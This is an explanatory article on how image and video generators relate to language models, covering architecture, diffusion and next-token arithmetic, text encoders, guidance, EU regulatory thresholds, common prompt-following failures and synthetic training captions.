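# Image and video generators and the language-model revolution: shared architecture, control by words, and consequences

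## What the question means, and how the two kinds of model work

Image and video generators turn a written description into a picture or a clip. They reached the general public at about the same time as chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which run on language models, neural networks trained on text to predict the next piece of it. People now use both in the same place, since ChatGPT and Gemini can answer a typed sentence with either a paragraph or a picture. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported that people were making 4 billion images a week in November across ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the company's interface for developers. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) gave a figure of more than 3 billion.

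For years, however, pictures and text came from different kinds of model. When OpenAI added its image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023, the chatbot wrote a longer, more descriptive prompt and passed it on, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI integrates its latest image generator DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT app* (2023). A separate network, called a diffusion model, then made the picture. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. A language model of the usual kind instead writes one token after another. A token is a unit of text, image or video that a model handles as one item in a sequence. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), ChatGPT reached DALL·E 3 through a "tool call", a request to an outside program, and some users' prompts never triggered one.

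In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL·E, ChatGPT's default image generator, with image generation built into GPT-4o, a model that also wrote text. The launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), said that image generation "should be a primary capability of our language models". Google describes its own image models in similar terms. Whether image generators belong to the language-model revolution therefore depends partly on the generator and the year, and partly on what "belong" means.

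### Four tests

The claim that generators are part of the language-model revolution can mean four things, and it may be true of a given generator in one sense but false in another.

*The architecture test* is whether a generator is a transformer, as nearly all large language models are. In a transformer, a design introduced in 2017, every token can draw on every other through a mechanism called attention. Many current generators are transformers, but the widely used image models of 2022 passed only in part. Tao's short review, *Text-to-image generation*, describes the main network of the latent diffusion models behind Stable Diffusion as a U-Net, an older design that shrinks an image through successive layers and then enlarges it again. The designers of these models added attention layers to the U-Net so that the text could influence the picture. Passing the test is also rather weak evidence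 that a generator is related to language models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) already cited transformers for speech, protein sequences and organic molecules, and few people would call a protein model a product of the chatbot boom just because it is a transformer.

*The recipe test* concerns how a model is trained. The recipe is a very large network trained on data from the internet, which developers then tune on feedback. OpenAI trained GPT-4o's image generation on online images and text together, then applied what it called "aggressive post-training". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* again likens its September 2026 image models to the company's other models, all trained on diverse data that includes public internet material. Google's image models have also been tuned on feedback. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image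 Model Card* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, but as safety measures, so it is unclear how much they affect the look of the pictures.

*The same-model test* is the strictest. A generator passes only if one set of weights (the numbers a network learns in training) produces both the words and the pictures. DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT failed it. OpenAI describes its successor, GPT-4o image generation, as an autoregressive model (one that produces its output one token at a time, each conditioned on those before) "natively embedded within ChatGPT". Google says in its model card that Gemini 3 Pro Image is "based on" Gemini 3 Pro. Outsiders largely have to trust these descriptions because neither company releases the weights, and "based on" could also describe a copy that Google trained further for pictures. The newsletter Interconnects relayed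 a guess that GPT-4o still uses diffusion, making a rough version autoregressively and passing it to a diffusion model to finish.

A generator passes *the interface test* if people can operate it with ordinary language. This is the easiest test, and DALL·E 3 passed it in 2023 while failing the same-model test. Earlier generators passed less convincingly. When OpenAI announced DALL·E 3, it conceded that text-to-image systems tended to ignore words, so users had to learn "prompt engineering", or phrasing requests in ways a model handles well. A search engine also takes ordinary words, so a text box is weak evidence of how the system behind it works. But it does change who can make pictures and how many get made, and most of the social consequences follow from that.

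### Predicting the next token

Suppose a user types *The kettle is on the*. The software splits this into five tokens (in English, tokens are mostly short words and fragments of longer ones) and converts each into a list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors pass through the transformer's layers. In each layer, attention adds to every vector some information from the tokens before it, in proportions that the network computes separately for each text. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Han, Mubarak and colleagues, 2025) describes this as weighing the importance of words relative to one another regardless of their position, and credits it with the success of large language models. After the last layer, the vector for the final *the* contains information about *kettle* and *on*.

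From that vector the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. With invented numbers, *stove* might get 0.60, *table* 0.15 and *counter* 0.10, with the remaining 0.15 spread over tens of thousands of other tokens. The software draws one at random in proportion to these probabilities, say *stove*, and adds it to the sequence. It then runs the network again on six tokens. Now a full stop might get 0.50 and *and* 0.20. If the draw yields the full stop, the probability of the whole continuation was 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. The same rule holds at any length:

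P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The software does not go back to change *stove* later. Everything that follows has to fit with it.

Training uses the same calculation on text whose continuation is already known. If the original sentence continued with *stove*, the penalty is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. If it continued with *table*, the penalty is −ln 0.15, or about 1.90. After each batch of examples, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and it repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is the answer. Bommasani and colleagues call this self-supervision and say it is important because annotation is expensive, which limits how much labelled data anyone can train on.

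Scale also brought an ability that nobody had trained for. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor GPT-2, could take on a new task given only a description of it in words. Prompting a language model in plain language comes from this ability. Developers then added the feedback phase, in which people rank a model's answers and further training makes the higher-ranked kind more likely.

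### Removing noise

Diffusion also manufactures its own training answers, by damaging pictures and having a network estimate the damage. A picture of two pixels is enough to show the arithmetic. Let brightness run from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and let the clean picture be (0.8, −0.4), a light pixel beside a dark one. The training program draws random noise, say (−0.5, 1.0), and mixes the two:

0.8 × (0.8, −0.4) + 0.6 × (−0.5, 1.0) = (0.34, 0.28)

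The two pixels are now almost the same grey. The network receives their values (0.34, 0.28), a number for the noise level, and the picture's caption, which a text encoder has turned into vectors. From these it has to estimate the noise. Suppose it outputs (−0.4, 0.8), which is off by 0.1 and 0.2. The average squared error is (0.1² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.025, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce it. Across millions of pictures and all levels of noise, from a light grain to nearly pure static, the network learns to tell noise from pictures that fit a caption.

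To generate, the software uses such estimates to move backwards. From the noise estimate it works out a provisional clean picture: subtract 0.6 × (−0.4, 0.8) from (0.34, 0.28), divide by 0.8, and the result is (0.725, −0.25). It does not stop there, because a single estimate is usually poor. It mixes the provisional picture with the estimated noise again, this time with less noise:

0.96 × (0.725, −0.25) + 0.28 × (−0.4, 0.8) = (0.584, −0.016)

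The gap between the pixels is now 0.60, after noise had reduced it from 1.2 to 0.06. The network then makes a new estimate from this cleaner input, and repeats this until no noise is left.

When a user asks for a kettle on a stove, the software has no picture to restore, so it starts from random numbers. At that point a vast number of kettle pictures fit equally well, and squared-error training favours their average, so the first provisional picture is a blur. Each step narrows the possibilities. Broad layout settles first and fine texture last, typically over a few dozen steps, and different starting noise leads to a different kettle. Many newer generators train the network to output a direction from noise towards image instead of the noise itself, but the loop is much the same.

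A diffusion model revises the entire picture at every pass, so it can still correct an early mistake in one corner, and the number of passes need not grow with the size of the picture. An autoregressive model predicts one token per pass and keeps what it has already produced. But it can stop at any point and produce output of any length, which is more useful for conversation than for a frame of fixed size.

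Both methods work in more than one medium. Diffusion replaced an earlier kind of image model, the generative adversarial network, which Tao faults for being hard to train and producing too little variety. According to Han and colleagues, researchers then applied denoising to audio, human motion and three-dimensional objects. Some developers have built diffusion models that write text. Autoregressive models can also generate images, provided the images are first converted into sequences.

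### How a picture becomes a sequence

A colour picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels holds 3,145,728 numbers, three for each pixel. Early diffusion models worked on pixels directly, and Tao names the computation this required as the main obstacle to using them widely. Latent diffusion reduced the computation with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress a picture and rebuild it. The generator does all its denoising on the compressed version, called the latent, and the second network converts the finished latent back into pixels.

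In a common set-up, the autoencoder shrinks each side eightfold, so the picture becomes a grid of 128 × 128 positions. Each position holds several numbers, 16 in many recent designs, for a total of 262,144, a twelfth as many as in the original. The generator then groups the grid into patches of 2 × 2 positions, which makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. Each patch becomes one token, a vector that stands for a square of 16 × 16 pixels. The picture is now a sequence with about as many tokens as 3,000 words of English.

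Compression matters because attention compares tokens in pairs. With 4,096 tokens, each layer compares about 17 million pairs. If the generator cut the uncompressed image into patches of 2 × 2 pixels, it would have 262,144 tokens and roughly 69 billion pairs, about four thousand times as many.

Once a picture is a sequence, a transformer can process it much as it processes a sentence. A generator can therefore share a chatbot's architecture and still work very differently. Given the 4,096 tokens, a diffusion transformer estimates the noise in all of them at once and repeats this a few dozen times. An autoregressive transformer produces them in order, often from the top left to the bottom right. Autoregressive models commonly need one more conversion, because a language model chooses from a finite vocabulary and a latent patch is a list of continuous numbers. Designers therefore build a codebook,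 a fixed list of several thousand typical patches, and replace each patch with the number of its nearest entry. The model then predicts these numbers as a language model predicts words.

Google also measures the output of its image models in tokens. The limit is 64,000 for Gemini 3 Pro Image, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) lists a limit of 4,000. These tokens need not correspond to 16 × 16 squares, so it may well be a coincidence that 4,000 is close to 4,096.

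### Where researchers and regulators draw the boundary

Most others who have had to decide whether language models and generators form one category have concluded that they do, for reasons closest to the recipe test. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues, more than a hundred people at Stanford University, coined the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision at scale, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. In their opening lines, they give the examples of two language models, BERT and GPT-3, and an image generator, DALL-E. They considered calling the whole class language models but rejected the term as "simply too narrow". They also rejected "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that such a model is unfinished, a base for others to build on, which they thought essential.

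The DALL-E they had in mind was the first version, an autoregressive transformer; OpenAI switched to diffusion with DALL-E 2 in 2022. A diffusion model trained on captioned pictures from the web still fits the definition, which covers how developers train a model and what others can do with it afterwards, not how it produces its output. The fit is less clear for the "wide range of downstream tasks". GPT-3 could translate, summarise or answer questions about history, whereas an image generator makes many kinds of picture. Whether that counts as a wide range is a matter of judgement.

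The European Union has had to make that judgement in law. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that wording is hard to apply, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, added an indicative criterion. A model counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, and it can either generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

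The working paper had proposed 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after concluding that several of its smaller reference models were research projects by academic or non-profit groups and did not represent what the Act should cover. The new figure approximates the computation needed to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. One of the eight models behind it is an image diffusion model with a billion weights, which took 200,000 hours of graphics-chip time to train. Assuming that each chip can perform 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and runs at half utilisation, the Commission arrives at about 10²³ FLOP. For a language model, it multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and by six, so 600 million weights and 36 trillion tokens give 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.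 At this size, the two kinds of model need about the same amount of computation to train. The comparison rests on a single diffusion model and does not extend to the largest systems.

The Commission put language ahead of other media because language models can use words to communicate, store knowledge and reason. "No other modality confers such a wide range ..." it wrote. It added that models that generate images or video typically have a narrower range, but can produce pictures varied enough for many distinct tasks. A model trained only to sharpen images, or only to fill in their damaged parts, is not general-purpose, even if its training used 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the criterion "not an absolute rule". A model can exceed the threshold and lack generality, or fall below it and still be general. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of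 Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

For now, a company that sells a large text-to-image diffusion model in the EU has the same basic duties as the maker of a chatbot's language model. It must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though open-source releases are exempt from some of the documentation duties. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

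## How a sentence steers a diffusion model

A prompt can affect the picture only after a text encoder has turned it into vectors. Since 2022 developers have increasingly used a language model as the encoder, so many diffusion generators now contain one. Several experiments have tried to measure how much the language model contributes, and their results do not quite agree.

### From words to pixels

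The software splits a prompt such as *a yellow book and a red vase* into tokens, here one per word, and adds markers for the start and the end. The text encoder, usually a transformer, turns each token into a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Attention mixes information between the tokens, so the vector for *book* should also contain some information about *yellow* and less about *red*. Most developers freeze the encoder's weights while they train the image network. During generation, the software runs the encoder once per prompt and uses the same vectors at every denoising step.

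The picture, meanwhile, starts as a latent full of random numbers. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, described the connection between the two that Stable Diffusion later used. They added cross-attention layers to the U-Net, in which every position in the picture draws on the tokens of the text:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

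The layer computes the queries, Q, by multiplying the vector at each position in the picture by a learned matrix. It computes the keys, K, and the values, V, by multiplying the text vectors by two other learned matrices. QKᵀ is a table with one score for every pair of position and word. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query, keeps them from growing with d, and the softmax function turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

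Suppose that d is 4 and that a book is beginning to form at one position. Leaving out the small words, suppose also that the position's scores are 4 for *yellow*, 6 for *book*, 0 for *red* and 2 for *vase*. Dividing them by 2, the square root of d, gives 2, 3, 0 and 1, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.24, 0.64, 0.03 and 0.09. The layer then blends the four value vectors in those proportions and adds the result, mostly *book* with some *yellow*, to that position. A position elsewhere in the picture has a different query, so it may receive mostly *vase* and *red*.

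The network does this in many layers and at every step, computing new queries each time because the picture has changed. When no noise is left, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass, without using the text.

Letting each position attend to separate words improves the pictures. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, which introduced Google's generator Imagen, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) also tried pooling the prompt into a single vector before passing it to the image model. The resulting pictures were of lower quality and matched their captions noticeably less well.

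### Turning up the prompt

A network can have the text available and still follow it only loosely. The standard remedy is guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the version that almost everyone adopted. During training, the program deletes the caption from a random share of the examples, 10% in Imagen's case, so that one network learns to remove noise both with a description and without one. To generate a picture, the software runs the network twice at each step and combines the two noise estimates:

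guided prediction = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the model makes its ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1, the software exaggerates the difference the prompt makes.

In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the noisy picture was (0.34, 0.28), and the network's noise estimate with the caption was (−0.4, 0.8). Suppose the estimate without the caption is (−0.3, 0.5).

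| w | Guided noise estimate | Provisional clean picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.3, 0.5) | (0.65, −0.03) |
| 1 | (−0.4, 0.8) | (0.73, −0.25) |
| 3 | (−0.6, 1.4) | (0.88, −0.70) |
| 6 | (−0.9, 2.3) | (1.10, −1.38) |

The caption made the light pixel a little lighter and the dark one darker, and guidance pushes both further in the same directions. At w = 3 the contrast is greater than in the original picture, (0.8, −0.4). At w = 6 both values fall outside the range of real pictures, −1 to 1. Saharia and colleagues traced the unnatural colours of strongly guided images to the network receiving its own out-of-range output at the next step, since such values did not occur in training. Clipping the values to the range gives (1, −1), pure white beside pure black. Imagen instead sets a limit at a high percentile of the pixel values at each step, clips to that limit and divides everything by it.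 If the limit here were 1.38, the result would be (0.80, −1.00), which keeps the lighter pixel from saturating.

Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using a category name in place of a sentence. They generated 50,000 pictures at each setting and scored them in two ways. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. Unrealistic or repetitive output raises it, so lower is better. The inception score is higher mainly when an image classifier recognises the pictures with confidence. Their w is one less than the w in the formula above, so the values here are converted to the formula's scale. The FID was 7.27 at w = 1, reached its best value of 2.43 at w = 1.3, and rose to 21.53 at w = 5. The inception score rose throughout, from 82 to 158 to 421. Strong guidance therefore yields pictures that are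 easier to recognise but more alike.

The best setting therefore depends on how the pictures are judged. Rombach and colleagues used w = 1.5 to compute FID, which guidance lowered from 23.31 to 12.63, but w = 10 for the sample pictures they printed. Someone who types one sentence and wants one picture to match it has little use for variety. Ho and Salimans were less sure that losing variety is harmless, since the loss may fall on things already rare in the training data. Guidance also doubles the number of network runs.

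### CLIP: encoders that learned from captions

Guidance can only amplify what the encoder's vectors contain. The first widely used encoder came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI built to recognise pictures rather than make them. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together, one for pictures and one for text. Each training step compares every picture in a batch of 32,768 pairs with every text, about 1.07 billion combinations, and adjusts both networks so that the vectors of the true pairs become more similar and those of all the other combinations less similar.

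CLIP suits an image generator because its vector for a word already reflects what the named thing looks like. Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text network as its encoder, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 generated pictures from CLIP's vectors. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), the next large version of Stable Diffusion, added a second text encoder.

Matching, however, does not require much grammar. CLIP can usually pick the right caption for a photograph out of 32,768 just by detecting that the photograph shows a book and a vase. Training would penalise it for confusing *a yellow book and a red vase* with *a red book and a yellow vase* only if both captions were in the same batch, which hardly ever happens. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, and found this three times less efficient than predicting which words occur in it, regardless of order.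 Switching to matching made training another four times as efficient. They also found that the size of the text network had relatively little effect on CLIP's performance, and kept it small, with 63 million weights in the base version and an input of at most 76 tokens.

### T5 and Imagen's encoder experiment

Saharia and colleagues instead used an encoder trained only on text. T5 is a Google language model from 2019 that learned to restore missing stretches in about 800 gigabytes of web text. Imagen uses the encoder half of its largest version, T5-XXL, and keeps the encoder's 4.6 billion weights frozen.

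To test the idea, they trained small image networks, each with 300 million weights, that differed only in the encoder, using two sizes of the language model BERT, five sizes of T5, or CLIP. They scored each network at a range of guidance strengths, using FID to measure image quality and CLIP itself to rate how well the pictures matched their captions. Larger versions of T5 scored better on both. They then kept the encoder the same and enlarged the image network from 300 million weights to 2 billion. They found that this also helped, but less than enlarging the text encoder.

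The comparison is somewhat uneven, because T5 grows nearly two hundredfold, from about 60 million total weights in its smallest version to 11 billion in its largest, while the image network grew about sevenfold. The experiment still shows that an encoder can be a bottleneck, and that relieving it takes little extra computation, because a frozen encoder needs no training and developers can compute the vectors for all the captions in advance.

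T5-XXL and CLIP performed equally well on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The Imagen team then compared them on DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts it had compiled in 11 categories, such as *A yellow book and a red vase*. For this test, they trained larger image networks, with a billion weights each, and showed people sets of pictures from both. The raters preferred the T5 version in all 11 categories. Saharia and colleagues attributed this to the kind of training, arguing that language models encode complex prompts better than networks trained to match captions. But T5-XXL was also about forty times as large as CLIP's text network, which has little more than a hundred million weights, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from that of size.

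### Joint attention in Stable Diffusion 3

In cross-attention the text affects the picture but the picture never affects the text. The vector for *vase* is the same at the first step, when there is only noise, as at the last, when a vase is visible. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, replaced this arrangement in Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3. They dropped the U-Net for a transformer and put the text tokens and the picture's patches into one sequence. Attention then runs over the whole sequence, with keys and values from both:

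K = [K_text ; K_image], V = [V_text ; V_image]

The semicolon means that one list follows the other, so every token can draw on every other. A picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels contributes 4,096 tokens and the prompt 154, for a total of 4,250. *Seg4Diff* (2025) describes four kinds of exchange within this one operation: picture to picture, picture to text, text to picture and text to text. The vector for *vase* now changes from layer to layer as the vase takes shape. Because words and patches are very different, Esser and colleagues gave each its own weights, and the two kinds of token interact only in the attention step.

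They trained several designs on the same 12 million captioned pictures. The version with joint attention and separate weights did better than a transformer with cross-attention, which did better than a hybrid of transformer and U-Net. Others followed quickly, and *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes this kind of transformer as the one modern generators adopt.

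Stable Diffusion 3 provides a second measurement of what a language model adds. It has three text encoders: two CLIP models and the language model T5-XXL. Training blanked each encoder's output independently 46.4% of the time, so that all three were blank in about 10% of cases (0.464³), as guidance requires. The finished model can therefore run without T5, and Esser and colleagues had people compare pictures made with and without it. The version without T5 won 50% of the comparisons on looks, 46% on how well the picture followed the prompt, and 38% on the spelling of words in the picture. T5 helped clearly only with very detailed prompts or longer text in the picture.

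That is a much smaller contribution than Imagen's experiment suggests. Part of the reason must be that Imagen's raters compared T5 with CLIP, whereas here T5 was added to two CLIP encoders, one of them considerably larger than the original. The image network was also trained without T5's input nearly half the time. Stability AI's customers could therefore leave out T5, saving the memory its 4.7 billion weights take up, and lose little on most prompts.

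### Vision-language models as encoders

Even so, developers did not go back to CLIP. FLUX.1, a 2024 generator from the German company Black Forest Labs, used CLIP only for a summary of the prompt and took its sequence of text vectors from T5 alone, as *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) notes. Its successor, FLUX.2, released in November 2025, replaced T5 with a vision-language model from Mistral. A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts pictures as input, and most current chatbots run on one.

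Alibaba had made the same change a few months earlier. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives three reasons for using the company's Qwen2.5-VL. Its training has aligned words with pictures, unlike a text-only model's. It is about as good at language as a text-only model. It also accepts pictures, so the same generator can edit existing images as well as make new ones. The software feeds the prompt to Qwen2.5-VL and passes the vectors from its last layer to the image transformer, without having the model write a reply.

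This literally combines the two earlier approaches. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Alibaba first used CLIP-style matching to train the part of Qwen2.5-VL that handles pictures, then connected it to a finished language model and trained the two together on questions about images.

The practice has become common among open models. Meituan's *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator that uses the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-VL as its encoder. It splits any words the user puts in quotation marks into single letters, because an ordinary token can stand for a whole word and does not directly represent its spelling. The developers found that this helped the model learn to write text in pictures faster and from less data. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) keeps the 2025 design, with a frozen Qwen3-VL as the encoder. Such a generator contains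 a complete chatbot model but still fails the same-model test, because a separate network makes the picture.

*Mamoda2.5* (2026) tested whether the bigger encoder is worth using by training four versions of an image generator from scratch, with the same data, settings and amount of computation. The versions differed in their encoder, either umT5 (a multilingual relative of T5) or the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, and in whether the prompt reaches the picture through cross-attention or by being placed in the same sequence. The scores below are from GenEval, an automated test that checks whether a picture contains the objects, colours, numbers and positions specified in a short prompt. The maximum score is 100.

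| Text encoder | Cross-attention | Same sequence as the picture |
|---|---|---|
| umT5 | 67.30 | 67.93 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.52 | 68.50 |

With cross-attention, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL scored lower than the plain text encoder umT5, but in a shared sequence it scored 0.57 points higher. *Mamoda2.5* concludes that the way text enters the network matters more than the choice of encoder. This holds clearly for Qwen3-VL, which gained 2.98 points from the shared sequence, but only just for umT5, which gained 0.63. The 0.57-point advantage over umT5 is small, and GenEval's short prompts may be too simple to show the benefit of better language understanding. On DPG-Bench, which uses long descriptions, Qwen3-VL gained a similar 2.40 points from the shared sequence. The case for a vision-language model seems to rest at least as much on editing, which a text-only encoder cannot support in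 the same way, as on following prompts more closely.

### Wrong colours, wrong numbers and missing words

The best-known failure of these systems is attaching a property to the wrong object, as when a request for a yellow book and a red vase produces a red book. Saharia and colleagues observed that DALL-E 2 generally struggled with colours when a prompt had more than one object. The cross-attention example shows how this can happen. If the encoder's vectors contain little information about which noun each colour belongs to, *red* and *yellow* get similar scores at the position where the book is forming. With a score of 4 for each, their weights would both be 0.20, and the book could come out either colour. DALL-E 2 was more prone to this error because it relied on a CLIP vector for the entire prompt, which captures what the prompt mentions better than how those things relate. GLIDE, an earlier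 OpenAI model whose text encoder was trained as part of the generator, assigned colours considerably better.

Esser and colleagues ran a range of models through GenEval in 2024. The figures are the share of pictures that were right.

| Model | Colour of one object | Colours of two objects | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
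| SDXL | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (largest) | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 coloured one object correctly three times out of four, and two objects about once in seventeen. Later models did far better, though not all of the improvement came from the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3's smallest and largest versions used the same three frozen encoders, yet at the same resolution the larger image network raised the score for colouring two objects from 0.34 to 0.43, for counting from 0.52 to 0.66 and for position from 0.16 to 0.40. Better training captions, with the encoders again unchanged, roughly doubled the two-object colour score of a smaller model. Some apparent misreadings of a prompt therefore arise in the image network, or from captions that never mentioned which object had which colour.

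Other objects never appear. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studies this problem in models with joint attention, so the two-way exchange has not eliminated it. The paper also offers a way to detect it. The text vectors in these models change along with the picture, so they contain information about what the picture already includes, and later layers can use this as a cue.

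Counting is difficult for a different reason. The word *five* can reach every position in the picture, but whether a fifth car is needed depends on what all the other positions contain. Using CLIP as the encoder did not help, because CLIP itself is poor at counting, as Saharia and colleagues point out. A stronger language model has not solved the problem either. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen-Image prompts in which the number was the answer to an arithmetic problem, such as a request for as many erasers as 3 − 2. All the answers were below seven, so the difficulty was not in drawing many objects. Qwen-Image got 13% right when the problem had one step and 7% when it had two. Its encoder could certainly work out 3 − 2 if it were writing a reply, but the image network receives only the vectors for the question,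 which need not contain the answer.

Diffusion models can mishandle word order when a sentence describes something unusual. DrawBench includes the prompt *A horse riding an astronaut*, and both Imagen and DALL-E 2 struggled with prompts of this kind. Imagen's text encoder, T5, learned to restore missing text, which requires using word order, so the encoder is unlikely to be the whole explanation in Imagen's case. The training pictures show many people riding horses and almost no horses riding people, and the image network has learned that pattern.

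Negation combines both problems. People who caption photographs write what is in them, so the word *elephant* nearly always accompanies an elephant, and *without* has no consistent look. Given *a room without an elephant*, cross-attention can still pass on the value vector for *elephant*, and guidance then amplifies whatever difference the prompt makes. The usual way round this is to keep the unwanted word out of the prompt and put it into a second, negative prompt. As *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) describes the method, the software uses the prediction for the negative prompt where the guidance formula has the unconditional one:

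guided prediction = negative + w × (positive − negative)

With *elephant* as the negative prompt and *a room* as the positive one, every step moves the picture away from elephants. This takes no extra computation because guidance already runs the network twice at each step.

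## Training captions and rewritten prompts

Some errors come from training captions that left out details, such as which object was red. Developers now address this by having a language model write the captions. Once the generator is in use, a language model often also rewrites the user's request before the image network receives it. A language model can do both jobs even when it is otherwise separate from the generator. Detailed captions create a need for rewriting because a generator trained on them works best with similarly detailed prompts, and users often write short ones.

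### Captions from the web

Early generators learned mostly from alt text, the description that a web page attaches to a picture for people who cannot see it. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023), the paper on OpenAI's DALL·E 3, gives examples of alt text that does not describe the picture. A photograph of a white bathtub came with *now at victorian plumbing.co.uk*, a quilt with an iron on it with *is he finished...just about!* and a jar of rhubarb liqueur with *23 (19 of 30) 1200*. A network trained to remove noise from the bathtub photograph with that caption learns nothing from the pair about the word *bathtub*.

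Even accurate captions leave a lot out. People name the main subject and skip the sink in the kitchen, the stop sign by the road, the number of objects, their colours and positions, and any writing in the picture. Early generators were bad at much the same things. The original web captions in *MONET* (2026), an open collection of captioned pictures, are still often unreliable, and some are unrelated to the picture.

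### How DALL·E 3 got its captions

Betker and colleagues built a captioner, which is a language model with one extra input, the vector that CLIP computes for the picture. Like people, the first version tended to leave out details. So they trained it further on a small set of captions that covered only the main subject, and separately on long captions that also covered the background, colours, style and any visible text. The short caption for the bathtub picture was *a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor*. The long one ran to about 75 words and mentioned three hanging lamps, a window and a potted plant, but it also included promotional language, saying that the lamps added "a touch of sophistication".

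To measure the effect, they trained three diffusion models on the same pictures, about a billion counting repeats. One model saw only the original captions, and the others saw 95% short synthetic captions or 95% long ones. Each model then made 50,000 pictures, and CLIP scored how well these matched their captions. Both models trained on synthetic text scored slightly better than the baseline against the original captions and markedly better against long synthetic ones, though the larger gain is partly because the same captioner had written their training text. Esser and colleagues later provided stronger evidence by roughly doubling a small model's score for colouring two objects through better captions alone.

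Betker and colleagues trained DALL·E 3 on 95% synthetic captions and kept 5% human text because a network picks up regularities in its captions, including unintended ones. If every caption begins with a space, for example, a prompt without one will work badly. They had compared mixtures with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% synthetic captions. They dropped the 65% mixture midway because it was far behind, and the 95% mixture did best.

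On DrawBench, GPT-V (a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures) judged 70.4% of the finished DALL·E 3 system's pictures correct, compared with 49.0% for DALL·E 2 and 46.9% for SDXL. OpenAI cautions in a footnote against attributing this gap to the captions, because DALL·E 3 had many other improvements that the company did not test separately.

The generator also inherited weaknesses from the captioner, a language model, through the text of its captions alone. Because the captioner was unreliable about where objects stood, DALL·E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as *to the left of*. It also could not reliably draw a named species, because the captioner had invented species names for drawings of plants.

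### Captioning since 2023

Most text-to-image models since then have trained on synthetic captions, according to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study that ran more than 300 controlled experiments on generator design. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes captioning by vision-language models as standard in the industry. Zeng and colleagues had five such models caption the same pictures, trained a generator on each set of captions, and found that the generators differed substantially.

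Developers now tend to write several captions for each picture. *GPIC* (2026), an open collection of 100 million pictures, includes lists of tags as well as short, medium and long descriptions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the model card of a generator that makes video with sound, reports that the model's audio and video training data had captions "at different levels of detail". The card also lists "diverse synthetic captioning" among its safety measures, on the grounds that it helps the model represent a wide variety of concepts accurately.

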